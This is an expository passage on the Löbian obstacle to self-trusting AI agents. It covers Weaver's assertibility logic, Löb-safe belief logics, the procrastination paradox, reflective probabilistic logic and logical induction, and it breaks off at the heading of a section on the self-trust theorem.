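Weaver changes the logic itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes an agent that may act once it has proved a statement A, but can find itself in any of these situations:

- A helper reports that it has proved A, without giving the proof.
- The agent proves that A has a proof, but the proof is too long to write out.
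- The agent proves that each case A(n) has a proof, but cannot prove "for every n, A(n)".
- The agent proves "either A is true or A has a proof", but cannot tell which.

In each case the agent seems to have good grounds to act, but its rule forbids acting. Allowing it to act on a proof that A is provable resolves the cases of the helper and the long proof, but not the other two. The agent also can't ignore the word "provable". PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1", and removing the references to provability turns this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

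Weaver adds a predicate for what is assertible, meaning that it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. Write Assert(A) for "A is assertible", and W for PA with Weaver's additions. The most important are:

- A → Assert(A), which Weaver calls capture.
- Assert(A → B) → (Assert(A) → Assert(B)).
- If A(n) is assertible for every n, then "for every n, A(n)" is assertible.
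- A single axiom that all the other axioms of W are assertible.

Weaver leaves out release, the principle Assert(A) → A. It would endorse every justification at once, including justifications that use release itself.

W proves that every theorem of W is assertible. Its axioms are assertible and its rule of inference preserves assertibility, so every line of a proof is assertible. Allowing the agent to act on Assert(A) resolves all four situations. For example, suppose the agent has proved "either A is true or A has a proof in W". A is assertible by capture in the first case and because it is a theorem in the second, so the agent can act without knowing which holds.

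W also proves that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because W cannot use it to prove that it is consistent. Weaver shows that acting on assertible statements is safe if the underlying arithmetic is sound. In that case, W proves no false statement of arithmetic, either alone or with any number of Asserts in front of it.

The sentence L, "L is not assertible", shows why release must be dropped. If L were true, capture would make it assertible, which contradicts L, so L is false. With release, an assertible L would be true, so L cannot be assertible. But then L would also be true, because it is the statement that L is not assertible. Weaver also gives up the assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false, because applying it to L would make a contradiction assertible. The agent can still argue by cases about ordinary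 arithmetic.

W keeps the facts about provability that Löb's theorem uses, but the agent relies on □φ → Assert(φ) instead of □φ → φ. The agent can no longer conclude that a statement is true just because it is assertible.

This helps less with a chain of agents than with a single helper. Suppose B does b only after W proves D(b) → Assert(G). A knows this theorem is assertible. If B does b, then D(b) is also assertible by capture, and A can derive Assert(Assert(G)), which has one more Assert than B's conclusion. An agent that accepts up to seven Asserts can therefore approve a successor that accepts up to six, but not one that also accepts up to seven.

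So the telomere returns as a limit on the number of Asserts. The designers can make this limit very large, such as 10²⁷, without strengthening W. But they cannot remove it by letting every agent accept any number of Asserts, because A would then need one particular number that covered whatever number B might use. By Löb's theorem, A could prove this only for statements it could prove without trusting B.

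A could instead approve any successor that acts only on assertible statements. W proves this about every agent that acts on theorems of W, so the chain could continue indefinitely. But A would then apply a special rule to successors instead of judging whether building B achieves G, which violates the naturalistic principle.

### Changing the rules of belief

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) finds the same problem in the logics that philosophers and game theorists use to describe belief and knowledge. If □φ means "the agent believes φ", Löb's theorem follows as before from a self-referential sentence and the three facts about provability. For belief, □φ → □□φ is called positive introspection, and it means that an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ. Necessitation is the rule that the agent believes every theorem of the logic.

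The usual logic of belief also has an axiom that the agent doesn't believe any contradiction. Then "if the agent believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is a theorem, because the axiom makes its condition false. By necessitation the agent believes this theorem, so by Löb's theorem it believes 0 = 1. The standard logic of knowledge, S5, has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, so by the same argument the agent knows every statement.

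Ahrenbach proposes two alternatives, called Reasonable and Supported Löb-Safe Epistemic Doxastic logic. Both keep self-reference, because people can reason about self-referential sentences and advanced artificial agents will be able to as well. The rules for combining beliefs and for believing theorems belong to every normal modal logic, so positive introspection is the obvious condition to give up. Without positive introspection, an agent can believe φ and not believe that it believes φ, and line 5 of the proof of Löb's theorem no longer holds.

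This protects belief, but not knowledge. Consider the sentence "I do not know this sentence". If I knew it, it would be true, so I wouldn't know it. Therefore I don't know it. But that is the sentence itself, so I have proved it, and by necessitation I know it. This contradiction doesn't depend on positive introspection, so a logic that keeps self-reference and the axiom that knowledge is true must also restrict something else, such as necessitation.

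Positive introspection is the general inference from believing something to believing that one believes it. Without it, a chain could continue indefinitely, because each agent could take it as an axiom that its successor's beliefs are consistent. But an agent that acts on proofs in PA cannot drop positive introspection, because PA proves □φ → □□φ. An agent without it would need beliefs that did not come from such a mechanical system, whereas A approves B by reading the program that produces B's conclusions.

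Another possibility is to use a theory that is too weak for Gödel's theorem to apply. The logician Dan Willard developed self-verifying theories, which can prove their own consistency because they give up basic facts of arithmetic, such as that any two numbers have a product. Bak complains that MIRI's work mentions such theories only briefly and gives no reason for concentrating on theories as strong as PA.

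A chain could use one self-verifying theory throughout, but a proof of consistency is weaker than the soundness schema that A needs. In Fallenstein's sequence, consistency was enough for trust about Π1 statements because each theory could prove that it would refute any false one by computation. A self-verifying theory lacks some of the arithmetic that this argument requires. Agents using it also couldn't prove many ordinary facts about the programs they build.

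Bak suggests instead that all the agents trust one system in which every program is certain to stop, such as Gödel's system T. Such a system is consistent, but an agent still has to prove that all the system's programs stop. For system T, that proof would also establish the consistency of PA, so an agent using PA could not find it. Bak lists a proof of the system's own consistency as a requirement, but is unsure whether it is necessary.

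## How too much self-trust lets an agent postpone its task forever

The repairs described so far are meant to give an agent enough trust in its successors, but an agent can also trust them too much. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces exactly the same situation at the next step.

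Suppose the agent considers waiting. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that it can safely wait again. It concludes that the button will end up pressed in both cases, so waiting seems harmless, and it waits. At the next step it has the same argument, so it waits again, and it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

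A comment on the forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* compares the reasoning to an induction with no base case. Every step relies on the next one, and the agent never presses the button.

### The argument in a formal theory

G(t) is the statement that the agent presses the button at step t or later. At step t, the agent waits if its theory T proves G(t + 1), and otherwise it presses. As in the chocolate problem, an oracle tells the agent whether a proof exists, so limits on its proof search don't matter.

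Suppose T includes the soundness schema for T itself, and write □ for provability in T. For any step t, the agent can argue:

1. The agent presses at step t + 1, or □G(t + 2), from its code.
2. □G(t + 2) → G(t + 2), from the soundness schema.
3. The agent presses at step t + 1, or G(t + 2), from lines 1 and 2.
4. G(t + 1), which is another way of writing line 3.

T therefore proves G(t + 1) for every t, and the agent waits at every step. Line 1 only describes what the agent will have proved by the next step, and line 2 uses self-trust to draw a conclusion about the button from that.

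Fallenstein and Soares get the same result with expected utilities. Pressing the button is worth 1, and waiting is worth whatever the unchanged agent's next action is worth. If the agent always waits, this rule makes the value of waiting equal to itself. Any number satisfies that equation, including 1, so an agent that never presses the button can value waiting at 1 without breaking the rule.

Fallenstein and Soares point out that the informal argument doesn't depend on how the agent works, only on the agent having enough trust in its successor's reasoning. This suggests that the trust itself causes the problem, even though a theory with its own soundness schema is also inconsistent.

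### Why an agent using ZFC presses the button

If T is ZFC, line 2 is missing, so the argument fails. The agent can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle prevents the procrastination paradox in ZFC, and that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out any other proof that would let this agent wait. The agent presses at step t only if ZFC fails to prove G(t + 1), the statement that the agent will press at some later step. A ZFC proof of G(t + 1) would therefore also show that ZFC fails to prove something, and hence that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC cannot prove this if it is consistent, so it never proves G(t + 1), and the agent presses at the first opportunity.

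The agent also rejects harmless delays. It can't justify using one step to install a faster version of itself that follows the same rule, even though that version would press the button immediately.

This escape depends on the agent's default action. Here the agent presses the button unless it can justify waiting. If its default were to do nothing, it would leave the button unpressed when it failed to find proofs. ZFC can prove that pressing is at least as good as waiting, because no outcome is worth more than 1, but the agent's suggester would still have to propose pressing.

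### Consistent theories that allow endless delay

The paradox also affects agents whose theories are consistent. In a note that MIRI released with other reports from its December 2013 workshop, Yudkowsky describes a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. According to the theorem, if each theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves the next one sound, the theories have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model of arithmetic contains the ordinary numbers and, after all of them, extra objects that satisfy the same axioms.

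Yudkowsky calls this the Procrastination Theorem. The button example gives a short proof for a computable sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, …. The agent at step t uses Tₜ and waits if Tₜ proves G(t + 1). Since Tₜ trusts Tₜ₊₁, the four lines above still work if □ now means provability in Tₜ₊₁. Every agent in the chain therefore waits, so G(t + 1) is false, yet Tₜ proves it. This means the ordinary numbers cannot be a model of Tₜ. In the models Tₜ does have, an agent presses the button at a step numbered by one of the extra objects, which no real agent ever reaches.

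The forum post *Vingean reflection* notes that the agents in Herreshoff's sequence put off their goal forever because they trust their successors to achieve it.

### What the delay depends on

Because Herreshoff's theories are consistent, they can show which changes to the example remove the paradox.

Suppose the agents must press the button by step 10. To wait at step 10, an agent would need a proof that someone presses after step 10 but no later than step 10. A consistent theory can't prove this, so the agent presses. The agent at step 9 can prove that its successor will press, so it waits, and so do all the earlier agents. The button is therefore pressed, but only at the last step allowed.

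Suppose that instead of a deadline, there is a 1% chance that the button breaks during each step. Pressing now is worth 1, and waiting is worth at most 0.99. The agent can't prove that waiting is at least as good, so it presses at once. Discounting has the same effect. If each step of delay halves the value of a press, waiting is worth at most half as much as pressing now.

*reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* attributes a more general condition to Fallenstein, that the utility function should be continuous, so that sufficiently late actions can make only a small difference to the total. In the discussion below the post, there is some doubt about whether people want such a utility function. The test is whether a wonderful civilization could last for some finite time and then die, with a result almost as good as existing forever. Anyone who thinks no finite time would be long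 enough has a goal that isn't continuous.

Discounting also fails if the reward for waiting grows faster than the discount shrinks it. For example, if the value of a press triples at each step and discounting only halves it, every press is worse than a later one. This problem arises because there is no best time to press, not because of self-trust. In Fallenstein and Soares's example, by contrast, pressing immediately is as good as any other plan.

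Whether endless postponement is a failure also depends on the form of the goal. If the agents want to keep wrong pairs out of the registers, they succeed even if each hands over to the next forever without writing anything. If the goal is to press the button, handing over is harmless for any finite number of steps, since a later agent could still press it, but the agents fail completely if they hand over forever. Computer scientists call the register goal a safety property and the button goal a liveness property.

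The register goal, that nothing bad happens up to any time t, is Π1, but the button goal, that an agent presses the button at some time t, is not. No computation for a particular time can refute the button goal, so even a consistent theory can prove it when it is false. Trusting the next theory to be consistent is therefore not enough for the button goal.

Changing the successor sometimes helps. If the agent builds a timer that presses the button at the next step, it can confirm this from the timer's code without trusting anyone's proofs. If each agent that waits passes the task to a successor one level lower in the ordinal hierarchy, an agent at PA+7 and its successors can wait at most seven times in total. But giving every successor a different theory is not enough, because Herreshoff's sequence also does that. According to the comment about the missing base case, the order of succession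 must be well-founded, meaning that no chain of successors goes on forever. This condition holds in a finite universe, and the first agent could also build such an order into its successors.

Another commenter on the post finds the paradox hard to take seriously, because real machines don't face infinite time and many reasoning systems fail on infinite problems. The reply is that a person sees at once, even in the infinite case, that someone has to press the button, so the formal model leaves out part of how people reason. Even in a finite universe, the agent stops delaying only if its reasoning takes the end into account. If its model of the world has no last step, it would keep waiting until its hardware failed.

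### A test with two sides

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, ask how agents can be very confident in agents that reason similarly "while avoiding paradoxes of self-reference". Any proposal therefore has to meet two requirements:

- An agent must be able to approve harmless rewrites indefinitely.
- An agent must not approve endless delay.

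*Vingean reflection* compares the task to steering between Scylla and Charybdis, the monsters on either side of a strait in Greek myth. The designs discussed so far do as follows:

| Design | Approves harmless rewrites indefinitely? | Refuses endless delay? |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC in every generation | No | Yes |
| A theory with its own soundness schema | Yes, but harmful ones too | No |
| PA+7, then the levels below it | No, at most seven | Yes |
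| Herreshoff's sequence | Yes | No |
| Fallenstein's sequence | Yes, for Π1 goals | Yes |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes, for safety over κ steps | Yes |

The designs that avoid endless delay all use theories that are sound if ZFC is sound. If an agent waits only when a sound theory proves that someone will press the button later, then someone will press it.

Parametric polymorphism also blocks the four-line argument, because κ drops by one when an agent trusts its successor's proof. Suppose the agent waits if its theory K proves "if κ > 0, then G(t + 1)". Trusting its successor's proof gives it only "if κ > 1, then G(t + 1)", which is not enough. When the goal was to keep the registers safe, the safe step that had just passed made up for the lost unit. Waiting doesn't make up for it here, because it brings the agent no closer to pressing the button.

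Soundness helps only if the agent demands a proof of the goal itself. Payor's idea of proving that proofs will exist does not require such a proof when we apply it to the button instead of the chocolate. Suppose we call the agent reliable at step t if it presses at step t or if T proves that it is reliable at step t + 1. Suppose also that the agent waits whenever T proves that it will be reliable at the next step, and presses otherwise. T can then prove from the agent's code that it is reliable at every step, so the agent waits forever even if T is sound. Payor's own definition avoids this because it joins its conditions with "and", so every program must take the chocolate itself.

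*Vingean reflection* argues that the two requirements are too easy to meet, because parametric polymorphism and a version of Herreshoff's sequence based on consistency already satisfy both, though nobody considers either a final answer. It proposes harder cases. In one, an agent can't rely on a theorem it wrote in a notebook earlier, for the same reason that Weaver's agent can't act on a helper's report. In another, an agent facing a difficult decision sees an identical copy of itself choose an action, and could save effort by imitating it. A reader objected that a reliable predictor could then tell the agent which action it was about to take, and the agent would conclude that the action was safe and take it, whatever it was. The post now specifies that the copy must have made the decision on its own.

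Replacing proofs with probabilities does not by itself prevent endless delay. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives an example that uses a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Let b(t) be the probability that the agent presses a button at step t or later. The agent must press at step t if b(t + 1) is below 1, and otherwise it may press or wait. If b(t) were below 1, b(t + 1) would be too, so the agent would have to press at step t, which would make b(t) equal to 1. Every b(t) must therefore be 1, and the agent is always free to wait. If it always waits, the probabilities are still consistent with one another, although it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares report almost the same failure in a probabilistic logic that Christiano and others designed to avoid the Löbian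 obstacle.

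## Replacing truth with a probability the agent can state about itself

The early LessWrong post that reported Yudkowsky's telomere comparison also suggests replacing proof with belief. People seem to get around Gödel's limits, and the post suggests they may do this by firmly believing things they can't prove. Most mathematicians are confident that ZFC is consistent, for example, although ZFC can't prove it. Belief is also a weaker commitment than proof, since someone confident of a statement today may doubt it tomorrow. An agent that handled mathematical uncertainty this way might be able to trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

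The post cautions that this may only replace one self-reference problem with another. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the statements it assigns a probability of 70% are true. No agent should believe it is well calibrated on every question, because some questions are about its own beliefs. A commenter asked whether an agent could at least consider itself well calibrated whenever it was not certain of the answer.

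### A probability in place of a truth predicate

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked out a formal version of the idea in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a loophole in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic contains its own truth predicate. Such a predicate, True, would satisfy True(φ) ↔ φ for every sentence φ of the theory's language. By the diagonal lemma, some sentence would then be equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which is a contradiction.

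Many logicians respond by discussing the truth of a language's sentences only in a richer language. Others let sentences like Tarski's be neither true nor false. Christiano and his coauthors object that such a language has no test for which of its sentences lack a truth value, and that in work on self-reference many useful statements lack one, not only deliberate paradoxes. They give such sentences probabilities instead. An agent has to treat most meaningful statements as uncertain anyway, so they think it loses little if some mathematical statements also get probabilities between 0 and 1.

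Write P(φ) for the probability that the agent assigns to φ, and let T be its theory, such as PA with axioms for the real numbers. The probabilities must be coherent, which means that:

- P(φ) = 1 for every theorem φ of T.
- Equivalent statements have the same probability.
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for all statements φ and ψ.

Any such assignment amounts to spreading a total weight of 1 over the models of T, where P(φ) is the weight of the models in which φ is true.

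So far, P describes the agent from the outside. To let the agent discuss its own probabilities, Christiano and his coauthors add a symbol Prob to its language. Prob(φ) is the agent's own expression for P(φ), and φ may itself contain Prob. The reflection principle connects the two. For every statement φ and all fractions a and b:

- If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Prob(φ) < b) = 1.

For example, if the agent gives φ a probability of 0.72, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.71 and 0.73, and also between 0.7199 and 0.7201. The margin can be arbitrarily small, but the principle doesn't make the agent certain that the value is exactly 0.72.

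The principle also allows an inference in the other direction. If the agent assigns any nonzero probability to Prob(φ) being at least 0.9, then P(φ) is at least 0.9. Otherwise P(φ) would be below 0.9, and the agent would be certain that Prob(φ) was below 0.9.

### The 0.3 sentence

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence H that is equivalent to Prob(H) < 0.3, or "you assign me a probability less than 0.3". The reflection principle leaves only one possible value for P(H):

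- If P(H) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain that Prob(H) < 0.3. But this is H itself, so P(H) would be 1.
- If P(H) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain that Prob(H) > 0.3. It would then be certain that H is false, so P(H) would be 0.

P(H) is therefore 0.3, and the agent is certain that its value lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001. Since H is equivalent to Prob(H) < 0.3, the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the value is slightly below 0.3, and a 70% chance that it is exactly 0.3 or slightly above.

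If the agent had to know its probabilities exactly, no value of P(H) would be consistent. With P(H) = 0.3, it would be certain that Prob(H) = 0.3 and therefore certain that H is false, which would make P(H) = 0. Closed intervals, with ≤ in place of <, fail in the same way because a and b could both be 0.3. Yudkowsky reported that the group had tried closed intervals without success. Christiano was content with the small error and compared it to computer arithmetic, in which programmers don't rely on two rounded numbers being exactly equal.

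### Why such probabilities exist

H has an acceptable probability, but countless other sentences refer to themselves or to one another, and their requirements might conflict. Christiano and his coauthors use Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that they don't. The theorem concerns a rule f that assigns each point x in a space a set f(x) of points in the same space. Under certain conditions, some point x belongs to f(x).

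Here, each point is a list of probabilities, one for every sentence. For a list P, f(P) is the set of coherent assignments that the agent could adopt if it took P to be the correct account of its own probabilities. Each assignment in f(P) gives probability 1 to the statement a < Prob(φ) < b whenever a < P(φ) < b. A list P that belongs to f(P) therefore satisfies the reflection principle.

The conditions of Kakutani's theorem hold:

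- The space has the right shape. All the probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which makes the space of lists compact and convex, as the theorem requires.
- f(P) is never empty. Take any model of T, interpret Prob in it as P, and give probability 1 to the sentences that are then true and 0 to the rest. This assignment belongs to f(P).
- The average of two members of f(P) is also a member, because a statement with probability 1 in both has probability 1 in the average.
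- Limits preserve membership. Suppose the lists P₁, P₂, P₃, … approach P, and a sequence of members of their sets approaches P′. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(φ) from some n onward. From that point, the members all give probability 1 to a < Prob(φ) < b, so P′ does too, and P′ belongs to f(P).

The intervals are open because of the last condition. The values 0.29, 0.299, 0.2999, … approach 0.3, which lies in the closed interval from 0.3 to 0.4, but none of the values lie in that interval.

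In the original statement of the result, the axioms of T could not mention Prob, so an agent using PA could not apply induction to statements about its own beliefs. Fallenstein pointed out that this restriction can be removed if the model in the second condition consists of the ordinary numbers. Induction then holds in the model for every property, including properties that involve Prob, so the proof still works.

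*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses the infinite-dimensional version of the same theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist. In that proof, the map either fixes an oracle's answer or leaves it unrestricted, much as open intervals let the agent be slightly wrong at the boundary.

Kakutani's theorem shows that P exists without giving a way to find it. No program can compute P, even roughly. Suppose a program always stopped, gave every theorem of PA a value above 1/2, and gave every sentence that PA refutes a value below 1/2. Consider the sentence "the program gives this sentence a value of at most 1/2". If the value is at most 1/2, PA proves the sentence, because PA proves the output of any program that stops, so the value should have been above 1/2. If the value is above 1/2, PA refutes the sentence for the same reason,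 so the value should have been below 1/2. A computable version has to let the probabilities change as the program keeps running.

### What the agent gets wrong about itself

An agent can't consider itself well calibrated even on questions it is unsure about, and the 0.3 sentence answers the commenter's question by showing this. The sentence, H, is the claim that Prob(H) is below 0.3. If the agent assumes that Prob(H) is below 0.3, then H is certain, whereas a well-calibrated agent would give H a probability below 0.3 under that assumption. The agent is unsure about H because it gives H a 30% chance.

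Rounding avoids the problem. An agent that assigns H a probability of 0.3 is already certain that Prob(H) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, so considering only that case leaves the probability of H at 0.3. The problem comes from exact cutoffs, such as the one in the rule "build the successor if the probability of success is at least 0.99".

A larger error comes from the sentence N, which is equivalent to Prob(N) < 1, the statement that the agent is not certain of N. If P(N) were below 1, the agent would be certain that Prob(N) < 1 and therefore certain of N, which is a contradiction. So P(N) is 1, and the agent is also certain of the equivalent statement that it is not certain of N, which is false. Yet it is also certain that Prob(N) is above 0.99, above 0.999, and so on.

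This leads to a mismatch between the agent's beliefs about individual cases and its belief about all of them. The general statement "for every n, Prob(N) is greater than 1 − 1/n" is true, since P(N) is 1, and the agent is certain of every case. But the general statement implies that Prob(N) is not below 1, which would make N false. Since the agent is certain of N, it gives the general statement a probability of 0.

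The agent's probabilities are still coherent because they put all their weight on nonstandard models. In these models, Prob(N) falls short of 1 by less than 1/n for every ordinary number n, but by more than 1/n when n is one of the extra objects. "For every n" includes those objects, so the general statement is false in these models even though every ordinary case is true. Herreshoff's theories are similarly wrong about contradictions in ZF.

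*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) uses a sentence like N to show that a few basic axioms about self-applicable probability become inconsistent when combined with the principle that an agent certain of φ is also certain that it is certain of φ. This principle is the probabilistic counterpart of positive introspection, which Ahrenbach's logics give up. The agent here keeps an approximate version. If it is certain of φ, then for any fraction below 1, such as 0.99, it is also certain that Prob(φ) is above that fraction, but it need not be certain that Prob(φ) equals 1.

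The designers know that the reflection principle holds for every statement, but the agent can't accept it as a general rule. According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, the agent cannot give any positive probability to the claim that its probabilities are coherent and obey the principle. The sentence N gives a short proof:

1. Assume the claim is true, and suppose that Prob(N) < 1.
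2. By the reflection principle, the agent is certain that Prob(N) < 1.
3. This is equivalent to N, so by coherence Prob(N) = 1, which contradicts line 1.
4. So if the claim is true, Prob(N) is 1 and N is false.

Since the agent is certain of N, it gives the claim a probability of 0. It is certain of each instance of the principle, such as that Prob(H) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it rejects the principle itself. The agents that used long telomeres or Fallenstein's sequence had the same weakness.

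Christiano asked whether an agent could obey a principle of this kind and also be certain that it does. It can for some quantities, if the principle requires only that the agent's overestimates and underestimates of its own probabilities balance out. H satisfies this weaker requirement because the agent's average estimate of Prob(H) is 0.3 to within any margin, however small.

### Certain that someone will press the button

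The agent's knowledge of itself is weak enough to avoid contradiction, but it still allows the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein reported this in *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic* (2014), and *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* also reports that Christiano's logic is vulnerable to the paradox.

A short argument shows how this can happen. As before, G(t) is the statement that the agent presses the button at step t or later. Suppose the agent is as demanding as possible. At step t it waits only if P(G(t + 1)) is exactly 1, and otherwise it presses. Now suppose that P(G(t + 1)) is below 1 at some step t. Then:

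1. P(G(t + 2)) is also below 1, because if the agent presses at step t + 2 or later, it presses at step t + 1 or later.
2. By the reflection principle, the agent is certain that Prob(G(t + 2)) < 1.
3. It knows its own code, so it is certain that it will press at step t + 1.
4. So P(G(t + 1)) is 1, which contradicts the supposition.

P(G(t + 1)) is therefore 1 at every step, so the agent's rule always forces it to wait. It never presses the button, even though it is always certain that it will press it later. The agents with a reflective oracle, by contrast, were free to press.

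Lowering the standard for waiting to P(G(t + 1)) ≥ 0.9 doesn't help, because the same four lines show that this probability never falls below 0.9, so the agent always waits. Breaking ties in favor of pressing helps the more demanding agent, since waiting is never better than pressing. But it doesn't help an agent that accepts a 10% risk of failure in order to leave the work to its successors.

Nonstandard models explain how the agent can be certain that it will press the button when it never does. In some of these models, it presses the button at a step with a nonstandard number, which comes after every ordinary step. In others, it presses the button at an ordinary step because its probability falls short of 1 by an amount smaller than any positive fraction. The real agent never reaches the nonstandard steps, and its probability is exactly 1. In the Procrastination Theorem that Yudkowsky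 described, endless delay also arises from nonstandard models.

Unlike the agent that used ZFC, the probabilistic agent can wait without a proof that it will press the button later. In line 2, it uses the reflection principle to get from a fact about its probabilities to a belief about how it will act, and this is enough self-trust for the paradox to arise.

### How much of the loss the principle removes

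When the draft appeared, Yudkowsky wrote that the group had not yet worked out whether or how the principle overcomes the Löbian obstacle to self-modification. He said they would need a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it. The 2013 paper gives an agent a way to describe its own beliefs, but it doesn't show that a chain of agents can use this to approve successors.

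A simplified handover suggests how this might work. Parent A and successor B use the same theory T and the same probabilities P, and B chooses an action b from a finite list. D(b) means "B does b", and G is the goal. B does b only if Prob(G and D(b)) is at least 99% of Prob(D(b)), meaning that G has at least a 99% chance of holding given that B does b. If no action passes this test, B does nothing, and G holds.

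Suppose that, for some action b, P(G and D(b)) were less than 99% of P(D(b)). Because this inequality is strict, the reflection principle would make A certain that the corresponding inequality holds for Prob. A would then be certain that B rejects b, so P(D(b)) would be 0. P(G and D(b)) would therefore have to be negative, which is impossible, so no such action exists. Summing over the actions and the case in which B does nothing gives P(G) ≥ 0.99.

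A can therefore approve B by the same 99% rule that B uses, without predicting which action B will choose and without the soundness schema. One of B's actions could be to build C in the same way, and C would also use T and the 99% rule. In this example, the principle removes the whole loss, because the axioms and the required chance of success both stay the same.

This example assumes that A gives a positive probability to building B. In comments on the draft, Fallenstein reported a problem with this when applying the principle to decision theory. An agent that is certain it won't take an action gives that action a probability of 0, and the principle then puts too few limits on the results it expects from the action. A could be certain that it won't build B, expect a disaster if it did, and so never build it.

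The calculation also depends on the list of actions being finite. If B can choose from infinitely many actions, A may be certain that B will take one of them even though the probabilities of the individual actions add up to less than 1. The remaining probability belongs to models in which B chooses an action numbered by one of the extra objects. The sum over ordinary actions doesn't cover these cases, so P(G) could be below 0.99.

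The example also assumes that A and B both consult a finished assignment P, which no program can compute. A parent usually builds a successor because the successor will calculate further and reach conclusions the parent hasn't. The reflection principle relates an agent's beliefs only to its current probabilities, so it gives A no reason to trust the different probabilities that B will have after more calculation.

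## Trusting one's own later probabilities

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* points out that the obstacle also arises when an agent reasons about itself, even if it never builds another agent. Self-trust means relying on one's own later conclusions before knowing what they are. An agent that uses PA and will keep searching for proofs until next week can't prove today that whatever it proves next week will be true. This is the simplest case because the later agent has the same code and the same theory, and has only calculated for longer.

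Self-trust needs probabilities that change as the agent calculates, which ordinary probability theory does not allow. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent agent must be as sure of φ as it is of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces coherence at every moment with a condition about betting, and requires coherence only in the limit. An algorithm that meets the betting condition is called a logical inductor.

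### Sentences as shares

Each sentence φ has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. On each day n, the algorithm sets a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1, and it must buy or sell at that price. The price is also its probability for φ on that day. A slow process publishes theorems. For PA, it might publish on day n every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that chooses how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell each day. It must compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, and its orders must depend continuously on the prices.

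Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the process publishes this theorem on day 10, the trader has spent at most $5 by then and gains 50 cents a day without risk from that day on. A trader exploits the prices if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses stay within a fixed limit. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of true and false that fits the published theorems and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader can therefore profit even from sentences that PA never settles. If PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither one alone, ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total and are together worth at least $10.

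A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices for logical sentences that cannot be exploited by any efficiently computable trader. Garrabrant and colleagues derive all its other properties from this resistance to exploitation. The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution in which every theorem has probability 1.

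The price of a theorem can also be close to 1 before its proof is published. Suppose a program can quickly write down a list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, whose proofs may be extremely long. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, a result that Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction. If the prices kept falling short of 1, a trader could keep profiting by buying these shares and waiting for the proofs. For example, PA proves, for each n, that the Goodstein sequence starting from n reaches 0. So from some day on, an inductor over PA is nearly certain on day n that the sequence starting from n reaches 0, long before any computer could follow it that far.

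Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's position when Srinivasa Ramanujan sent him many unproved results. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust later ones he couldn't check.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Finding prices that one trader can't profit from is the easier part. The algorithm knows the trader's strategy for the day, so it can calculate what the trader would order at any prices. One way to adjust a set of prices is to raise each one by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lower it by the number it would sell, keeping it between $0 and $1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys a share only if it already costs $1 and sells one only if it already costs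 $0, so it can't make a profit.

The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. The trader's total gain therefore stays below $1.

The algorithm resists every trader at once by combining them into one. It lists all the efficient traders and adds the nth to the mixture on day n. It includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget and scales down each copy's orders so that it can't lose more than its budget. Later traders and larger budgets get smaller weights, which keeps the total loss of all the copies below $2. If any trader on the list could exploit the prices, so could one of its copies, and that copy's gains would eventually outweigh the losses of all the others, giving the mixture unlimited gains. But the algorithm sets prices that keep the mixture's gains below $1, so no trader on the list exploits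 them.

Continuity serves the same purpose here as the open intervals in the 2013 reflection principle. A trader that bought a sentence below 30 cents and sold it at 30 cents or above could leave the algorithm with no stable price. A continuous trader that buys at a lower price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between.

### The self-trust theorem

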